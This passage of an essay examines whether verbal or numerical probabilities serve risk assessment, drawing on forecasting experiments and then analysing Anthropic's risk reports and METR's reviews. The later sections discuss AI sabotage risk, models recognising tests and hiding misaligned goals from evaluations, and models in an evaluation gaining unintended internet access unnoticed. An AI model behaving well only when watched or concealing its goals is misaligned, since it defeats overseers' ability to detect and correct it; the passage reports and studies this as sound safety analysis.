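Levi had accepted the consequence that a rational person may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that a person with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and, independently, Sahlin and Weirich found a gap in the argument. Suppose a person always chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value, and foresees that she will do the same next time. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will then accept B, because that guarantees $5, so she takes both bets.

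Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but added that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. This would make it a poor rule for a safety committee, which should welcome inspections.

Elga's argument shows that a person who uses a range needs to consider her decisions together. A committee can do that by keeping minutes and looking at related projects at the same meeting. It is hard to see why the risk of missing a guaranteed $5 should oblige its members to produce an exact probability for an accident they know very little about. They may not need one anyway, because if their whole range is below 1 in 5,000, the flood defences are the better choice at every probability in it.

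### Rules that leave probability out

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin, for instance, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it without exception leads to absurd choices. The *Epistemic Utility Arguments* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between £2 for certain and a bet that pays £1 if the number of stars is even and £1 million if it is odd. Someone following maximin would take the £2, because the bet might pay only £1.

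The committee might still find maximin attractive for catastrophes. The worst outcome on its list is the $10 billion accident, so under maximin it should prepare for that, without having to estimate the likelihood. But the members had to decide what went on the list. A meteorite could destroy the plant and the whole town, and neither project would help. If the members include it, both projects have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. If they leave it out because it is too unlikely, they have made a rough judgement of probability before applying the rule. They could avoid that judgement by leaving out every event that neither project would affect, but they would still have to decide which accidents at the plant were credible.

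Safety margins often involve a similar judgement. An engineer who builds a tank to withstand three times the highest pressure she expects has assumed that pressures above that limit are rare enough to ignore. But if the pump physically can't exceed a certain pressure, she can design the tank for that maximum without asking how often the pump will reach it.

People who apply a fixed limit may not need a probability, even if the people who set it did. To fine a factory, for example, an environmental regulator has to establish that its emissions exceeded the legal limit, and a 0.43 probability that they did is no basis for a fine. Also, many figures that assessors present as probabilities are frequencies. If pollution has damaged 43 of a region's 100 ponds, it is clearer to say so than to report a 0.43 probability of damage. These are good reasons not to insist on a probability in every assessment,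 but they don't help a committee decide how strict the limit should be for a plant that has never had an accident.

The blog post *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* rejects the idea that decisions imply probabilities. It responds to a story by Alexander in which a president learns that an alien spacecraft is about to land. The president would alert the military but not the banana plantations, and Alexander infers that the president thinks an attack is more likely than a request for bananas. According to the post, the president simply thinks of options, criticises them and keeps the one that best survives criticism. The president rejects alerting the plantations because it "won't accomplish anything".

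This is probably a better description of how people decide, but the criticism only works if the president thinks the aliens are unlikely to want bananas. Alexander is therefore right that the choice depends on a judgement of likelihood. But that judgement is only a comparison, which the president could make without having a numerical probability for either event.

### Having a probability and writing one down

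Even if an ideal reasoner would assign an exact probability to everything, it doesn't follow that a committee assessing a chemical plant should write one down. Unlike an ideal reasoner, the committee hasn't thought of every way the plant could fail. Its members might learn more by spending an afternoon asking a chemist what else could go wrong than by debating whether the probability of a leak is 4% or 5%.

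Imitating the ideal in one respect can also make the result worse if the imitation falls short in others. Suppose the right probabilities are 2% for each of the three known routes and 9% for all the routes nobody has thought of, for a total of 15%. The members give each known route 5% and forget the rest, so their total is also 15%. If careful calculation corrects only the three known routes, the total falls to 6%, which is a much less accurate estimate of the danger even though their reasoning has improved.

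This doesn't show that explicit numbers usually do harm. The committee has to act on some view of the danger, and a written figure gives colleagues something to challenge. Experiments, not coherence theorems, would have to show whether people who write down figures do better overall.

Coherent probabilities can also be inaccurate. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* points out that coherent reasoners expect their own probabilities to be well calibrated even when they are terrible. In simple problems, enough data will eventually correct anyone who gave the truth some chance at the start, but a plant of a new design has no such record. The committee could put the probability of the accident at one in a billion, divide it consistently among the three routes and be coherent, even if a cracked valve made an accident this year almost certain.

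## Do explicit numbers improve judgement in experiments?

Even if rationality doesn't require the safety committee to state a probability, stating one might still help. A number might convey information that "low" leaves out. But people who aren't used to giving numbers may give bad ones, and readers may assume that any number is based on data. Researchers have tested these possibilities, mostly with questions about foreign policy.

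### What rounding loses

The largest test uses forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentages for such questions as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 of these forecasts, which 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The researchers wanted to know how much accuracy would be lost if the forecasters had used a few broad categories, as people do when they use words. Their method had three steps:

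1. Score the original percentages with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, and replace each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Two bins imitate phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. Three imitate low, moderate and high confidence. Seven imitate a scale of likelihood words, either with equal bins or with ODNI's unequal ones.
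3. Score the rounded forecasts and calculate how much the penalty has grown on each question. If it rises from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, the loss is 25%.

The table gives the average loss for each group.

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | ODNI's seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
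| Trained, working in teams | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

Rounding forecasts to two or three bins made every group noticeably less accurate, but rounding them to ODNI's verbal scale reduced the forecasters' overall accuracy by less than 1%. That is a smaller loss than we might expect from the researchers' conclusion that vague assessments systematically lose information. But the figure depends on readers taking each word to mean the middle of its official band, and they often don't.

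Rounding forecasts to the middle of a wide band can make them much less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 events and exactly one of them happens. Her penalty is 0.0001 for each of the 99 that don't happen and 0.9801 for the one that does, an average of 0.0099. If "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 50%, rounding turns each forecast into 25%. The penalties become 0.0625 and 0.5625, and the average rises to 0.0675, almost seven times as high. When 30% is the right forecast, the same rounding raises the average penalty by only about 1%. ODNI's scale does less damage because its lowest band is narrow, so rounding 1% to the middle of that band, 3%, raises the average penalty only to 0.0103.

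The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their median penalty was 0.032, so a small extra error was a large percentage increase. A few questions with penalties close to zero can also inflate an average of percentages. The superforecasters' median loss from two bins was 142%, still severe but far below the average of 562%.

### Which forecasts and which people

Friedman and colleagues checked whether the losses came only from easy questions. They separated out 109,240 forecasts of 5% or below or 95% or above, made within two weeks of a question closing. They divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead people were forecasting. The findings were generally consistent across these groups, and knowing a question's region or topic did little to help them predict how much precision it would support.

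The results were more mixed for extreme forecasts, meaning those below about 15% or above about 85%. Rounding these to the midpoints of seven equal bins raised the average Brier penalty across all forecasters by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median. The researchers also tried a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Under that rule, rounding the extreme forecasts improved the median score by 7.5%, though rounding still reduced accuracy everywhere else on the scale. Superforecasters lost accuracy at every level under both rules, most of all at the extremes.

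Rounding can help because many people's extreme forecasts are too extreme. For example, rounding a 1% forecast to 7% improves the expected Brier score if events given that forecast happen more than 4% of the time. Friedman and colleagues take the mixed result as a sign that extreme forecasts did not drive their overall finding. That seems right, but the result is discouraging for the committee because the chemical accident belongs at the bottom of the scale, where most forecasters' exact figures were least useful.

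The researchers also estimated how many categories each person could use reliably, by rounding the person's forecasts into more and more bins until the researchers could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. For a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster, their simplest statistical model implies only about 3.6 bins. These estimates may be too low, since a loss of accuracy is harder to detect for someone who made few forecasts.

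An hour of training in probability added roughly two-thirds of a bin. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy, which undermines the objection that only people who are good at maths can use numbers.

When the volunteers could choose their own figures, they gave multiples of ten in 49% of forecasts and other multiples of five in 25%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, points out that speakers often use multiples of five as approximations. "A 65% chance" may therefore be less exact than it looks, but this won't mislead a listener who knows the convention.

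### Words or numbers, assigned at random

Everyone in the rounding study started with a numerical estimate. Friedman and colleagues don't think this threatens their conclusions. They argue that an analyst must already know roughly what probability she has in mind before she can choose a word. Critics of the implicit-probability argument deny this. If a person thinks only "unlikely", she has no more precise estimate, such as 3%, for rounding to remove.

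Randomly assigning people to use words or numbers is more informative. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) did this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 208 officials at the US National War College and 1,561 members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. Each person answered 30 factual questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and made five forecasts. One group gave percentages, and the other chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

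To score the phrases, the researchers replaced each one with the average percentage that the numbers group gave within the same band on the same question. They rounded the percentages the same way, so that neither group benefited from finer distinctions.

The people who used numbers were less accurate than those who used words, with Brier penalties 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher among the public. They were also more certain. The officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 when they used words, and this excess certainty accounted for the difference in accuracy. The researchers had suggested beforehand that someone who wants to express slight doubt with a number may start at 100% and come down to 90% or 95%. Given a list of phrases, the same person may choose "very likely", which on ODNI's scale covers probabilities as low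 as 80%.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Someone who says "remote" may mean 1%, but the researchers' lowest band went up to 14%, so they may have scored her answer as a higher probability than she meant. When they instead used typical readings of the phrases from earlier research, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for the public. The least accurate respondents also accounted for much of the gap. Among respondents with better than median accuracy, the difference between words and numbers was not statistically significant.

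This result can be reconciled with the rounding study. Untrained volunteers who worked alone lost only 0.5% of their accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts into seven bins, so their forecasts contained little useful precision. The survey respondents answered a list of questions without the tournament's training or practice. Numbers probably help practised forecasters but make it easier for careless ones to be overconfident.

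However, people can also be overconfident when they use words instead of numbers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials called 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. The officials showed similar biases whether they answered in numbers or in words, which suggests that switching to words would not eliminate overconfidence. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it.

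These were quick survey answers, and officials may be more careful at work. Friedman cites an analysis showing that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident.

### The illusion of rigour

Even a well-judged number could do harm if readers relied on it too heavily. The US National Intelligence Council avoided precise numerical ratings in 2007 for this reason, saying they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

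The worry arises partly because people tend to say "37%" when they have counted something and "maybe" when they are guessing. So a resident who hears that the chemical accident has a 1-in-5,000 chance may suppose that engineers calculated it from records of failures, even if the committee settled on it in an afternoon's discussion. She can make this mistake even if she understands probability well. The committee could correct her by explaining how it reached the figure, as in "about 1 in 5,000, but nobody has any records for this design".

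In their 2017 experiments, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested three ways in which numbers might distort decisions by giving an illusion of rigour. Numbers might make people more willing to take risks, exaggerate their reaction to good or bad odds, or make them less willing to wait for more information. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help foreign security forces. Some saw the chances in words and others in numbers. All of them used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting.

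The results did not support any of the three predictions. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered average support for action by 0.45 points. A group of 199 officials at Air University, another military college, read a single version of the hostage scenario. Support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11, respectively. Among the 208 officials at the National War College, support for action fell by only 0.10 points across all the scenarios, which could easily have been chance.

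But on the version that the Air University officials read, support fell by 0.92 points among the War College officials and by 0.98 among the public. The figures in that version may help explain why. Analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the suspected compound at 65%, and the chance of rescuing them alive if they were there at 80%. A reader can multiply these to get a 52% chance of a successful rescue. Readers given words instead of numbers were told that the two things were "likely" and "very likely", and may have concluded that the raid would probably succeed.

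The numbers may also have made the raid seem more dangerous than the words did. The researchers translated "unlikely" as 35% when describing the risk of harming civilians, but the intelligence professionals in Wark's survey most often took the word to mean 20%. If readers of the verbal version did the same, they had good reason to support the raid more. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

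The experiment was also a fairly weak test of the worry, because both versions of the hostage scenario told readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, and the percentages were all multiples of five. A figure such as 0.02%, given without that warning, might have a different effect.

In other circumstances, numbers make people more willing to take risks. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in the UK a series of lottery tickets that might pay £2. They described the chance of winning either as a percentage or in the IPCC's words, and asked each person the lowest price they would sell for. People who saw "75%" asked for 154 pence on average, close to the ticket's expected value of 150, while those who saw "likely" asked for 140. Misreading doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people who took "likely"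 to mean about 75% still asked for about 23 pence less than the numbers group, after adjustments for age and other characteristics.

Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described. Their finding resembles what one would expect from the illusion-of-rigour argument, except that the participants were right to rely on the percentages, which were the real odds of the lottery. Relying on percentages in the same way is dangerous when they are guesses.

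### Whether numbers earn more trust

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, sometimes with an indicator of its confidence. Before learning whether the answer was correct, people trusted the chatbot slightly less with a percentage than with a word label, by 0.13 standard deviations. We would expect the opposite if listeners took a number as a sign of data. Afterwards, the type of indicator made no detectable difference, and people trusted the chatbot far more if its answer had been correct.

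The researchers had also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer. People can evidently assume that a confident claim has been checked, whether or not it includes a number. But the chatbot was answering factual questions, and people may treat forecasts differently.

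Psychologists have compared verbal and numerical forecasts of similar meaning by asking people to judge a fictional financial adviser. The adviser says either that a stock is "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it has "about a 20% chance" of doing so. If the stock rises, people find the adviser who gave the number more credible, but if it falls, they prefer the one who said "unlikely". "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility of a gain. There is no detectable difference in credibility between an adviser who says "likely" and one who says "about a 70% chance".

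Numbers may have a clearer advantage when a source admits uncertainty about a statistic. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes an experiment on COVID figures with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Adding a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figures but not in their source, whereas saying only that the true number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, describes the effects of expressing uncertainty in words as relatively small. This is mildly encouraging for a committee that wants to publish a range, although a range around a count of infections is based on data and the committee's would not be.

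*Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) reports an experiment by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which two advisers assessed the same stock. When both gave a 60–69% chance that it would rise, most listeners gave the same range. When both said a rise was "rather likely", many listeners concluded that it was "quite" or even "very" likely. Raising the estimate makes sense if the advisers have separate evidence, but not if they have read the same report. A committee whose members all rely on one engineer could therefore reach a stronger conclusion if they give their views in words rather than numbers.

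### From tournament questions to rare accidents

The rounding study offers the best evidence that numbers carry useful information, but its conditions were much more favourable than the committee's. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. They could also learn how earlier questions had turned out and adjust, which the committee can't do. Few of the tournament questions were about one-in-a-thousand events, and the Brier score would hardly distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 1 in 5,000.

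Stating a small probability doesn't ensure that people use it sensibly. In Bodenberger and Thommes' lottery, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning £2 had an expected value of 2 pence. People who saw "1%" asked for about 75 pence on average, and so did people who saw "exceptionally unlikely". The design may have confused them, since they were choosing from only ten tickets. But even if one ticket in ten had won, each would have been worth only 20 pence.

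Greater accuracy doesn't always change a decision. Friedman and colleagues accept that moving an estimate from 70% to 80% will often make no difference, but argue that across many decisions some such shifts will be critical. The committee has only one decision to make, and it depends on whether the accident's yearly probability is above or below 1 in 5,000. Someone who can reliably tell 20% from 30% may not be able to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

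The committee could still copy some of the tournament's conditions. Its members could take an hour's training and then forecast smaller events at the plant, such as valve failures or minor leaks in the next three months. These events happen often enough to score the forecasts. The members would learn whether they tend to be overconfident, and perhaps something about how the plant fails. None of the experiments tested whether skill at such forecasts carries over to forecasting an accident with a chance of 1 in 5,000.

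## What do the ratings in AI companies' risk reports commit them to?

AI companies face the same problem as the committee, but with much larger potential losses. They have to judge how likely their models are to contribute to catastrophes that have never happened, and they often express these judgments in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their overall ratings are phrases such as "very low".

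### From "very low" to "low"

The series began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions (roughly, ones contrary to what the developers intended) that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They said they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance.

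Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four risks separately. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating in its August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

| Date | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low, but not completely negligible |
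| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
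| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Press accounts of the August change shortened February's sabotage rating to "very low", leaving out that the risk was not negligible. Anthropic also used the words loosely when it summarized the February findings, calling all four risks "low" although it had rated three of them "very low". So "low" sometimes meant a level above "very low" and sometimes included it.

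The April rating shows that a risk can rise while its rating stays the same. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also much more capable than earlier models, and staff were letting it work with less supervision. The company concluded that the risk had risen but was still "very low". The same thing could happen in report after report, with no obvious point at which the rating would have to change. If a company started at 0.001%, doubled its estimate in every report and wrote "very low, but higher than before" each time, its estimate would pass 0.5% at the ninth doubling.

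Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. In February it rated the risk of contributing to "catastrophic" outcomes, and in April to "significantly harmful" ones. The April rating also left out harm from outside use, because few customers had access to the new model. Anyone comparing the two ratings is therefore comparing slightly different events, as Kennedy may have done with the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance".

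### What changed in August

According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The company added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating to allow for greater uncertainty. Anthropic also had one of its models review the draft and published the review, which describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

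In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, the blogger thezvi finds no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey" as a result. The blogger would lean towards "medium", but without strict definitions it is hard to say what people who disagree about the rating are contesting.

A company could announce several different changes in its view of a risk as a move from "very low" to "low". Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's staff privately put the risk at 0.1% in February. By August, they might have raised their estimate to 0.5%. They might instead have kept 0.1% as their best guess but widened the range around it from 0.05–0.2% to 0.01–2%. Or they might have kept both the guess and the range but had weaker evidence for them, because a test they relied on had stopped being informative.

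A rating may change because the evidence behind it has weakened. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models can do. That comment was about the model's capabilities, and Anthropic gave a different reason for the misalignment rating, but a reader who saw only the ratings could not have known which reason applied.

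A wider range can also mean a higher probability. According to thezvi, the August report defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. That expected harm goes up when people become less sure of a reassuring argument. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1% if they are not. Someone who is 99% sure of the arguments should put the overall chance at about 0.02%, while someone who is 90% sure should put it at about 0.11%, more than five times as high. On this definition, allowing for uncertainty raises the risk, and Anthropic's remark that its arguments still support "very low" makes sense only if Anthropic is taking those arguments at face value.

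The Next Web's description of the change as reflecting uncertainty, "not new evidence", seems too strong. Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that it would have noticed serious misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at a competitor prompted a large review. This is evidence about how much Anthropic notices, though it doesn't show that any model had the goal of causing a catastrophe.

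The August report also contains a second revision. Anthropic had discovered that some of its safeguards against biological misuse had not covered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, including when it wrote the February report. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic now says that the risk in February was "low", rather than the "very low" it published then. Anthropic made the first revision, which changed the wording in the same way, out of general caution.

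### Words inside a formula

As thezvi describes it, Anthropic divided the misalignment risk into parts in August and treated each of the main parts as a product of three factors: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is a quantitative model, although Anthropic used words instead of numbers for its values.

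Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to detect. If they do, it thinks the harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% will put the chance of unmitigated harm at 2%. One who takes them to mean 0.1% and 80% will put it at 0.02%, a hundred times lower.

A defender of verbal ratings could correctly reply that the argument needs only upper bounds. If the probability of the misalignment is below 0.1%, the chance of unmitigated harm is also below 0.1%, however well the safeguards work. But someone still has to supply the bound, because "very unlikely" doesn't specify a number.

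Expected harms add up, so even without numbers, we know the total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rated one part, the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model, as "low". As thezvi notes, the total is then at least "low" too. If Anthropic was using the words consistently, its arguments could not have supported an overall rating of "very low". But it may have been using "low" in the general sense it used in February's summary, in which case readers can't tell from the rating which level that risk belongs to.

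### What METR agreed to

Outsiders have checked some of these ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees with that rating but finds significant issues with the reasoning behind it. The reviewers agree that five of the eight routes to harm contribute little risk, and "mostly agree" about the other three. They are uncertain about one of the report's four central claims, that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

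METR's first main objection was that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Its second was that Anthropic had given little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do unaided, and had made few predictions that anyone could prove wrong. METR also noted that Anthropic never said how often a model would have to misbehave before the company suspected it of having dangerous goals.

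METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against a large risk, but it doesn't help tell small risks apart. If the chance of an incident were 0.5% a quarter, the chance of six weeks without one would be 99.8%, and at 0.001% a quarter it would be almost exactly 100%. Sabotage might also go unnoticed for a long time, since by Anthropic's definition the catastrophe comes later.

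The reviewers were more critical of February's "very low" rating for automated research and development, the risk that AI speeds up technical progress faster than the world can manage. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

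METR would probably have rejected the rating on that evidence alone. It accepted "very low" because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR and Anthropic therefore gave the same rating for partly different reasons.

Anthropic and METR may not have meant the same thing by "very low". If Anthropic had 0.001% in mind and METR 0.5%, they would still have agreed on the phrase, despite differing by a factor of 500. Sherman Kent's colleagues likewise agreed on "serious possibility" while having different odds in mind. METR's reviewers would presumably have objected if they had thought the chance was 10%, so their agreement implies a loose upper bound, but each reader has to guess what it is.

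The rest of METR's work hardly depended on having a number. A reader can see why 16 answers are weak evidence without knowing what probability they were meant to support. Anthropic gave its ratings in words, but readers can still trace its reasoning, a benefit DNV valued in quantitative studies. A number would have helped with the narrower question of how far the estimate should move if METR's criticisms are right.

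### How a small risk accumulates

The vagueness matters more when a company takes the same risk repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means a 0.5% chance of some disaster each quarter, independent of other quarters. The chance of at least one disaster in five years, or 20 quarters, is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. If "very low" means 0.001% a quarter, the five-year chance is about 0.02%.

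| Meaning of "very low", per quarter | One company, five years | Four companies, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Most people would want to stop an activity with a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and many would accept one with a 0.02% chance if the benefits were large. The last column assumes that the four companies' risks are independent. If the companies use similar methods, the same flaw might affect them all, and the chance of at least one disaster would be closer to the figure for a single company.

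Anthropic's April rating gives no time period, so readers can't tell whether to add it up over quarters. Anthropic wrote that "very low, but higher than for previous models" described the risk its systems added to the risk from other developers. It believed the same phrase also described the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Both could be true, but only because the phrase is broad enough to cover the risk from one company and from several.

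The rating describes the chance of sabotage, which would only make a catastrophe more likely. In the February report, Anthropic gives the example of sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood starts at 2%, an increase of half adds one percentage point. A 9.5% chance of such sabotage then adds about 1 in 1,000 to the chance of catastrophe, and a 0.02% chance adds 1 in 500,000. Anyone who reads "very low" as the probability of the catastrophe itself will overestimate the risk Anthropic meant, perhaps by a lot.

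### What a decision to deploy implies

Even if the wording of a rating doesn't imply a particular probability, Anthropic's decisions might. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In February, Anthropic concluded that the benefits did justify the risks. By break-even reasoning, this conclusion commits the company to believing that the probability of catastrophe is lower than the benefit divided by the loss.

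Suppose a year of deployment brings the world $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 quadrillion, the figure Posner used for a bioterrorist attack. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year. For someone who thinks human extinction would be a thousand times worse, because of all the people who would never live, it is 1 in 10 million. Two people could therefore both approve of the deployment while disagreeing widely about how much risk is acceptable.

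Competition raises the ceiling further. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If 90% of the risk would remain after Anthropic withdrew, because rivals would take over its customers, then deploying adds only a tenth of the risk. The ceiling would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

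In its main argument in February, Anthropic also justified its activities partly by how a company at the front of the field can reduce risk, such as by showing that safety practices are practical and informing the public about AI. If its leaders believe that this work cuts the yearly chance of other developers causing a catastrophe by two percentage points, they could accept a 2% yearly chance (about 0.5% a quarter) of causing one themselves, even without counting any other benefit. The decision to deploy is therefore consistent with even the higher reading of "very low", provided that Anthropic believes its influence reduces risk by enough.

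A decision not to release a model is no easier to interpret. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release the model it calls Model 2, although staff were using it heavily. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so the decision may imply nothing about whether it thought the public risk exceeded its ceiling.

The policy attaches definite consequences to a rating of "high". If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others would pose the risk anyway, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company's public mission, must also approve the Risk Report. These requirements give "high" a practical meaning without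 a number, but they also give the company a reason to avoid that rating.

### Limits stated in advance

Other developers' commitments are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies that 12 AI companies had published for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). The table gives the median score in each area and the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found at any of the 12.

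| Area | What a good policy would do | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Look for unknown dangers as well as known ones | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | State the largest acceptable risk and measurable warning signs | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Specify safeguards in advance and check that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Say who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

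To score well on risk tolerance, a company would have to state the probability and severity of the largest risk it will accept. It would then have to translate that limit into measurable signs of danger, pair each sign with a required level of protection, and commit to pausing if it couldn't provide that protection. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition, numerical or verbal.

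These grades are for written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance explicitly. The first applies the implicit-probability argument to limits. They argue that a company that names no acceptable level of risk still defines one through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find it hard to scrutinise. They are right about the scrutiny, but the choice of safeguards doesn't fix a limit any more precisely than the decision to deploy does. The second reason, which seems stronger, is that people can compare an explicit limit with later versions to see whether the company has weakened it.

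In 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people making them, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is worried about. The Next Web pointed out that the company's models may already give significant help, yet do not meet the new threshold. Readers could argue about the change because both versions were in writing, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known if it had quietly changed what it meant by "very low".

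But both of those thresholds were verbal, so people can notice that a limit has moved even if it isn't a probability. There is also a reasonable case for keeping limits verbal. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, though it admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that some discretion may be pragmatic.

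A numerical tolerance would also be of little use if nobody could estimate the risk well enough to apply it. Suppose a company promises to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and its experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Whether it keeps its promise then depends mostly on whose estimate it adopts.

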